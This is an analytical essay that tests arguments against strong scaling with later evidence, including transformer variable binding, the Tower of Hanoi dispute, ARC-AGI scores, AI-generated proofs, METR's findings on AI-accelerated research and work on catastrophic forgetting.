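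The commenter thought a big enough forest might lead to AGI, but was less confident about forests than about networks. The commenter's reason, which seems right, was that people would probably have noticed and used forests if they generalised better. Like the lookup table, the thought experiment shows that steady improvement is not enough, but it gives no reason to think that networks generalise as poorly as forests.

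### Symbols inside transformers

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes part of the eighth argument precise. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, so the number of steps it can take in sequence does not grow with the length of the problem. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer that answers at once cannot solve every case of even a basic problem such as whether a path connects two points in a network, as in a maze. Writing out intermediate steps and reading them back removes this limit. If the number of these steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

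Skalse was therefore right about a transformer that has to answer immediately, and he had already accepted in the comments that chain of thought brings networks much closer to reasoning with variables. But these theorems only cover what a transformer can express, and the copying network could also express the right rule.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer to give the value of a variable in short programs made of lines such as "a=1" and "b=a". Finding the value could require tracing back through up to four assignments, and the programs also contained other chains as distractions. The model at first gave random digits, then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the top of the program, and only later learned to follow the chains. By altering the network's internal activity and observing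 how its answers changed, the team found that it had learned to use that activity as a memory with addresses, in which attention heads (the components that move information between positions) carried values from one line to another. The order in which the model learned resembles one of Skalse's examples. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that young children who are taught that pouring does not change an amount at first learn this only for the containers they have seen, and at some point grasp it in general.

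This model was trained on a single task with a great many programs, so Skalse could still say that the data had forced it to learn the solution. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Webb and colleagues meet that objection better by studying Llama 3 70B, a general language model. They gave it sequences of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had it complete a new one, a task in which remembering which words usually occur together doesn't help. Heads in the early layers marked each token by its role in the pattern, heads in the middle layers continued the pattern of roles, and heads in later layers fetched the token that filled the predicted role. These roles and tokens are very close to variables and their values. Such patterns are tiny compared with a scientific theory, but Fodor's argument requires that networks lack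 combinable symbols, and at least some networks have learned to use something like them.

### The dispute over long puzzles

Apple researchers seemed to find the opposite a few months later. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The models did well on moderately difficult puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although their length limit allowed more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Marcus publicised the results in his essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025).

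The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen noted that the longest solutions ran into limits on output length, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's test had no solution. When he asked models to write a program that prints the Hanoi moves, they did so correctly. He later said he had meant the piece partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but Apple had made a real mistake by including unsolvable puzzles.

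The scoring also exaggerates the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish the ten-disc puzzle about 36% of the time and the fifteen-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, almost never. A low, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability, but it does not explain why the models cut their reasoning short or why they failed at some river crossings that take only a few moves. Apple's results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, but poor evidence that they did not know the procedure.

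### From five-state mazes to ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles test argument 9 more directly. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised them to measure how well a system copes with problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task follows a different logic, and none requires language or knowledge beyond what small children have, such as the idea of an object and simple counting. The winning score in the annual competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

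ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is, and then plan a route to it, which is much harder than solving a maze described in words. A full score requires completing every level with no more actions than people need on their first play. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models began at 0.51% and had reached only 7.78% by July.

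The early failures were much as Skalse would have expected. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook a new game for one from their training data. Others correctly identified the effect of an action but could not infer a general rule from it, or completed a level without learning how the game worked.

By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% when it could also retain its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did so by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented, and planning with them. Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the standard score to 81.2%, according to Faisal. Developers may have trained their models on similar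 games, so the rise does not prove that a model could master any unfamiliar format without preparation. But the test games were hidden, so remembering solutions would not have been enough.

Other systems reach high scores by having a language model write ordinary programs. Zeng and colleagues had models express each game's rules as code, check the code against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights, although the higher figure includes second attempts at games where the first had gone badly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Several agents wrote and tested programs separately, and then another agent revised their answers.

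Marcus has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and in 2025 he said that models that run code had proved him right. He has a point about what intelligence requires. But a code interpreter is old technology, and attaching one to a language model is a minor addition by Skalse's standard, so the success of the combination supports the broad scaling hypothesis.

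Symbolic search on its own performs much worse. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program-finding system with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 each. This fits what both sides said in 2023 about inductive logic programming, that it needs very few examples but covers only a small part of what people can do.

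Small networks trained from scratch better show the bias a transformer has before pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one in 90 minutes on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the tasks in the original ARC-AGI but 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch has since reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Transformers can evidently learn some rules from little data, but the best scores are much higher, which suggests that pretraining supplies much of the useful bias.

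Marcus remains sceptical. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* quotes his December 2026 prediction that AGI will not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) puts more weight on cost, arguing that models may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. The ARC-AGI results count against his claim about understanding but have little bearing on his claim about reliability, since a system can have learned the right rule and still make a mistake somewhere in a long task.

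## Whether text prediction leaves out research ability and lasting learning

The sixth argument in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* rests on the worry that a model could learn real rules from its training text, but only the rules of writing. The AI systems that safety researchers fear could do original science and plan to take over the world, but language models learn to write text that would be "maximally unsurprising if found on the internet". Skalse asks why being good at predicting the wording of research papers should make a model able to write new ones, run a company or plan a military operation. He is challenging premise 3, that a near-perfect predictor would have developed circuits for most of what intelligence does.

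A commenter answered, much as Gwern had, that the simplest program that predicts people's written reasoning and analysis of experiments plausibly does the reasoning itself. Someone could then chain its reasoning steps together to do research. Skalse replied that this might be wrong, and that training almost certainly does not find the simplest program. A network might instead resemble his giant random forest, "a truly massive ensemble of simple heuristics". He thought IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had worked in roughly this way. The commenter asked why intelligence could not be such an ensemble. Skalse agreed that it could under a loose definition of intelligence, but doubted that such a system would handle situations far from its training data.

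Another commenter gave a reason why a predictor might do better than the people it learned from. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and writers get each one right 80% of the time but make many different mistakes. Only about 1% of writers get the whole argument right. The right step is still the most likely one at every point, so a model that always picks the most likely continuation gets all 20 right. The commenter was borrowing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between noise and bias. Picking the most likely continuation removes random errors but keeps any error that most writers share. This helps more with long calculations than with new ideas, which often correct something that nearly everyone believes.

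The first commenter also rewrote argument 6 to apply to people, whose brains learn to repeat whatever led to food and sex, not to do science. Skalse replied that animals are good at getting food and sex but do no science, though he added that he considered argument 6 "to be one of the weaker arguments" he knew of. That seems fair, because the argument shows that training on text does not guarantee research ability but gives no particular reason to think the ability will be missing.

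### Misjudging what machines can do

Argument 6 relies mostly on argument 1, which is about people's poor record of predicting AI. Early researchers expected vision and robot movement to be easier than planning and reasoning, but the opposite was true. Skalse imagines that a few years before his post, most people would have expected self-driving cars to be easier to make than a program that writes fiction. People have also been wrong about which abilities depend on which. Many thought a program would need abstract ideas such as "controlling the centre" to beat every human at chess, but searching through moves was enough. Anyone who says that predicting text well requires the ability to do research may be making the same mistake.

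Argument 2 adds that language makes the mistake easier to make. In nature, only intelligent creatures produce language, so people credit any fluent system with intelligence. Many users thought ELIZA was clever, though this 1960s chatbot mostly turned their statements back into questions. One commenter on Skalse's post unintentionally gave another example by citing ChatGPT's multiplication of four-digit numbers, with written working, as proof that it could reason in language. Another commenter asked it for 1,024 × 2,047 and got an answer that was far off. The first commenter tried again, could no longer get correct multiplications either, and suspected that the program had changed in the five weeks since the first attempt.

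Neither argument favours long timelines, though. If people cannot tell which abilities depend on which, they also cannot be confident that research needs something that text prediction fails to provide. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

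People also still overestimate what models can do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) admitted that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, which it could not. So although forecasters have been too slow to predict which tests models would pass, Patel at least would have overestimated what a model that passed them could do in a job.

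### Mathematics that nobody had done

Mathematics is a good place to test argument 6 because fluency doesn't help a proof pass a computer's line-by-line check. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, November 2025) asked why the trillions of tokens that language models had generated included no correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. That question is now out of date. On 6 October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a "deluge" of 377 proofs from OpenAI, and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was disproved two months later.

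The conjecture is that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as the sphere. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous, reversible map connects them. They are smoothly the same if some such map also has no kinks or infinite slopes in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. The function is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. Because another map might work where one fails, refuting the conjecture requires a space for which every possible map fails.

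OpenAI's internal model did this with invariants, quantities that must agree if two spaces are smoothly the same. One of its proofs relies on counting monopoles, which here are solutions to certain equations on the space, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. Lean checked only that a counterexample exists, while OpenAI also argues in its papers that there are infinitely many.

The origin of the ideas is clearer in the other proof. It uses "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted that the proof follows a research programme Morrison had helped develop. The model therefore used tools that people had made, as most mathematicians do, to settle a question those people had not settled.

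A stricter sceptic could still ask whether this is the right sort of novelty. In Benson-Tilsen and Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence requires having ideas "originarily", or at their source. He says a child works out what a chair is largely without help and learns the word afterwards, whereas a language model copies the concept from text. Abram Demski, also an AI safety researcher, agreed that models did badly on new problems. They discussed textbook category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) flawlessly, but made basic errors as soon as he left the textbook, and their proofs of new theorems tended to assume what they were meant to prove. The proofs of 2026 have made these observations out of date, but they have not settled whether a model could have invented lasagna modules, which few human mathematicians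 could have done either.

OpenAI has not said how it trained the model, so its success cannot show what text prediction does on its own. In Demski's account, a pure predictor can at best reach the level of whatever people produce in large amounts, and later training stages raise that limit. Training on human ratings raises it to the quality people can recognise, which is higher because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it again, since it can reward lines of reasoning that no person would have thought of.

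### Research at Anthropic

The best evidence outside mathematics comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the study. The team studied data on released and unreleased models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that growth in computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

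Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Progress comes from more computation and better methods. If computation used to supply between a third and a half of progress and has not sped up, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. In the simplest model, where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that labour must increase four to nine times, then raises this to roughly ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve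 times.

All this depends on the doubling, which is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Still, METR had not set out to find a large speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

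Speeding up research is also different from doing it alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which suit reinforcement learning best. Choosing a question worth years of work has no such answer, and neither METR's assessment nor the OpenAI proofs measure how well models do it.

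Anthropic's models had certainly gone beyond text prediction, since METR received data on their reinforcement learning as well as their pretraining. Argument 6 may therefore still be right about pure predictors, which nobody now uses for research. But it has held up badly as an objection to the broader view that Skalse set out to oppose, which allows for additions such as reinforcement learning. The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI's model was trained using an idea that would count as a breakthrough by his standard.

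### Why new learning erases old

Argument 10 concerns what happens after training, when "catastrophic forgetting" stops a model from simply learning on.

A network with a single weight, w, can show the effect. It answers w·x to an input x. Task A is to answer 1 when x is 1, and training sets w to 1. Task B is to answer 6 when x is 2, so training on B alone then moves w to 3. The network now answers 3 on task A. Training reduced the error on task B to zero, but that error doesn't include mistakes on task A.

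One weight cannot satisfy both tasks, but extra capacity doesn't solve the problem. If we add a constant b, so that the answer is w·x + b, the values w = 5 and b = −4 solve both tasks. Training on A and then on B will not find them. Starting from a solution to A (w = 1, b = 0), gradient descent on B changes w twice as fast as b, because the input is 2, and stops when B's error disappears, at w = 2.6 and b = 0.8. The answer on A is then 3.4, which is even further off than with one weight. Training on both tasks together does reach the shared solution, and developers can similarly protect a model's old abilities by mixing old material with new. That is practical for occasional updates to a large model, but much less so for a system that should learn a little every hour.

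The commenter who had defended text prediction asked why the argument didn't apply to people, who "forget stuff all the time". Skalse suggested that people are more strategic about what they forget. The commenter thought this was mostly false, except that people write things down, which a language model could easily do too. Skalse admitted that he didn't know the research well. A better answer would have been that human forgetting is rarely catastrophic, in that someone who takes up the violin doesn't lose the ability to drive.

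### Context, notes and weights

The commenter's suggestion about notes has since become ordinary practice, but notes do only part of the work of memory. A model can draw on new information in three places:

- **Its context**, the text in front of it while it works. It can use this at once and in full detail, but loses it when the session ends.
- **Stored notes**, which it writes to a file and reads back later. These last, but the model has to find the right note, and some skills are hard to put into words.
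- **Its weights**, which hold what it can do without looking anything up. Changing them risks catastrophic forgetting.

GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only the notes it chose, and not its earlier reasoning, which shows how much can be lost when a model's context is reduced to notes.

Researchers have made progress on changing weights with less loss of what a model already knows. If models forget because their weights serve many purposes, changing fewer weights should help. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using models with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one input. To teach new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary training text did. The model's score on a standard set of general-knowledge questions then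 fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The models learned the new facts equally well in each case.

Getting knowledge into the weights efficiently is a separate problem. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study material and train on that, using reinforcement learning to reward material that improved its later answers. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. However, as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. These experiments tested facts and short passages, which are far less than an employee learns in a year. But they suggest Skalse was right that the solution might be simple, since Lin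 and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting with a fairly simple rule about which weights to change.

### Learning on the job

Several sceptics now base their case mainly on this gap. AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. One of his examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training pipeline for each would not be worthwhile. He thinks people are valuable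 because they pick these things up from a few remarks and some practice.

Patel still expected AGI within a decade or two, and human-level continual learning after perhaps another 5 to 10 years of progress. He also anticipated the objection that teaching a common skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it repeatedly at every company. He accepted this for skills such as using a browser, but thought that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge.

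The strongest replies came from a commenter on Skalse's essay, who argued that a model with enough varied practice might become good at handling new situations in general, using its context and notes, and so would not need to change its weights on the job. The commenter also argued that thousands of copies of a model can gather experience at the same time. Even if the model needs a thousand times as much data as a person, the developer can pool the copies' experience, train on it, and release a new version that has learned the job sooner than a person would. The commenter conceded that this would not work for something like winning a war, because nobody can send each copy into a separate war to gather experience.

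The commenter also argued that if AI accelerates research enough, 5 to 15 years of remaining work could shrink to between one and three. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that has it. METR's assessment, published eleven months later, makes the commenter's idea easier to believe, but a doubled pace would only cut Patel's 5 to 10 years to two and a half to five. Reaching the commenter's range would take a fivefold acceleration. It is also unclear whether a speed-up measured on well-defined tasks carries over to a problem that may need a new idea.

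Patel also wrote that models are becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue since then has weakened his claim about usefulness. Professional forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed that by July. But Patel puts the earnings of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars, and even $100 billion is at most about 1% of that, so his claim that models fall far short of a human employee could still be true.

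Bouchard makes a much more confident version of the argument, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000 because AI learns so slowly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Even with Bouchard's generous estimate of 23 years of practice for a human professional, people learn more than 2,500 times faster. A professional who loses to AlphaStar can also study how it plays and return with a new strategy, while AlphaStar's skills stay fixed.

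The comparison is unfair in one respect, because AlphaStar started with no experience outside StarCraft, while its opponents had a lifetime of it. A pretrained language model is closer to the human players' position. GPT-6 Astra outdid the typical human tester at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with its weights fixed throughout, so a model with frozen weights can learn quickly within a task. Demski adds that in a competition called BabyLM, researchers got transformers to about GPT-2's level of language on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Bouchard has a stronger argument about what a model with frozen weights retains after the task ends.

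### Physical skill

Sceptics also argue that text may never supply some abilities. LeCun objected to training on text because it contains too little about the physical world, and Bouchard adds that models cannot yet learn from video in anything like the way they learn from writing. Patel argues that existing robots have good enough hardware, since people need very little practice to do useful work with them by remote control. Patel sees the problem as learning, because developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

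Demski replies that models don't have to improve at everything at once. If they get good enough at AI research, they can help solve whatever they still lack, including robotics. That would not make today's models AGI, since learning to handle a new tool is partly a cognitive task. But original research and long-range planning, the abilities Skalse was most concerned about, mostly don't require hands. As Skalse's first argument describes, the reasoning that early researchers thought was hard has also arrived before the movement they thought was easy.
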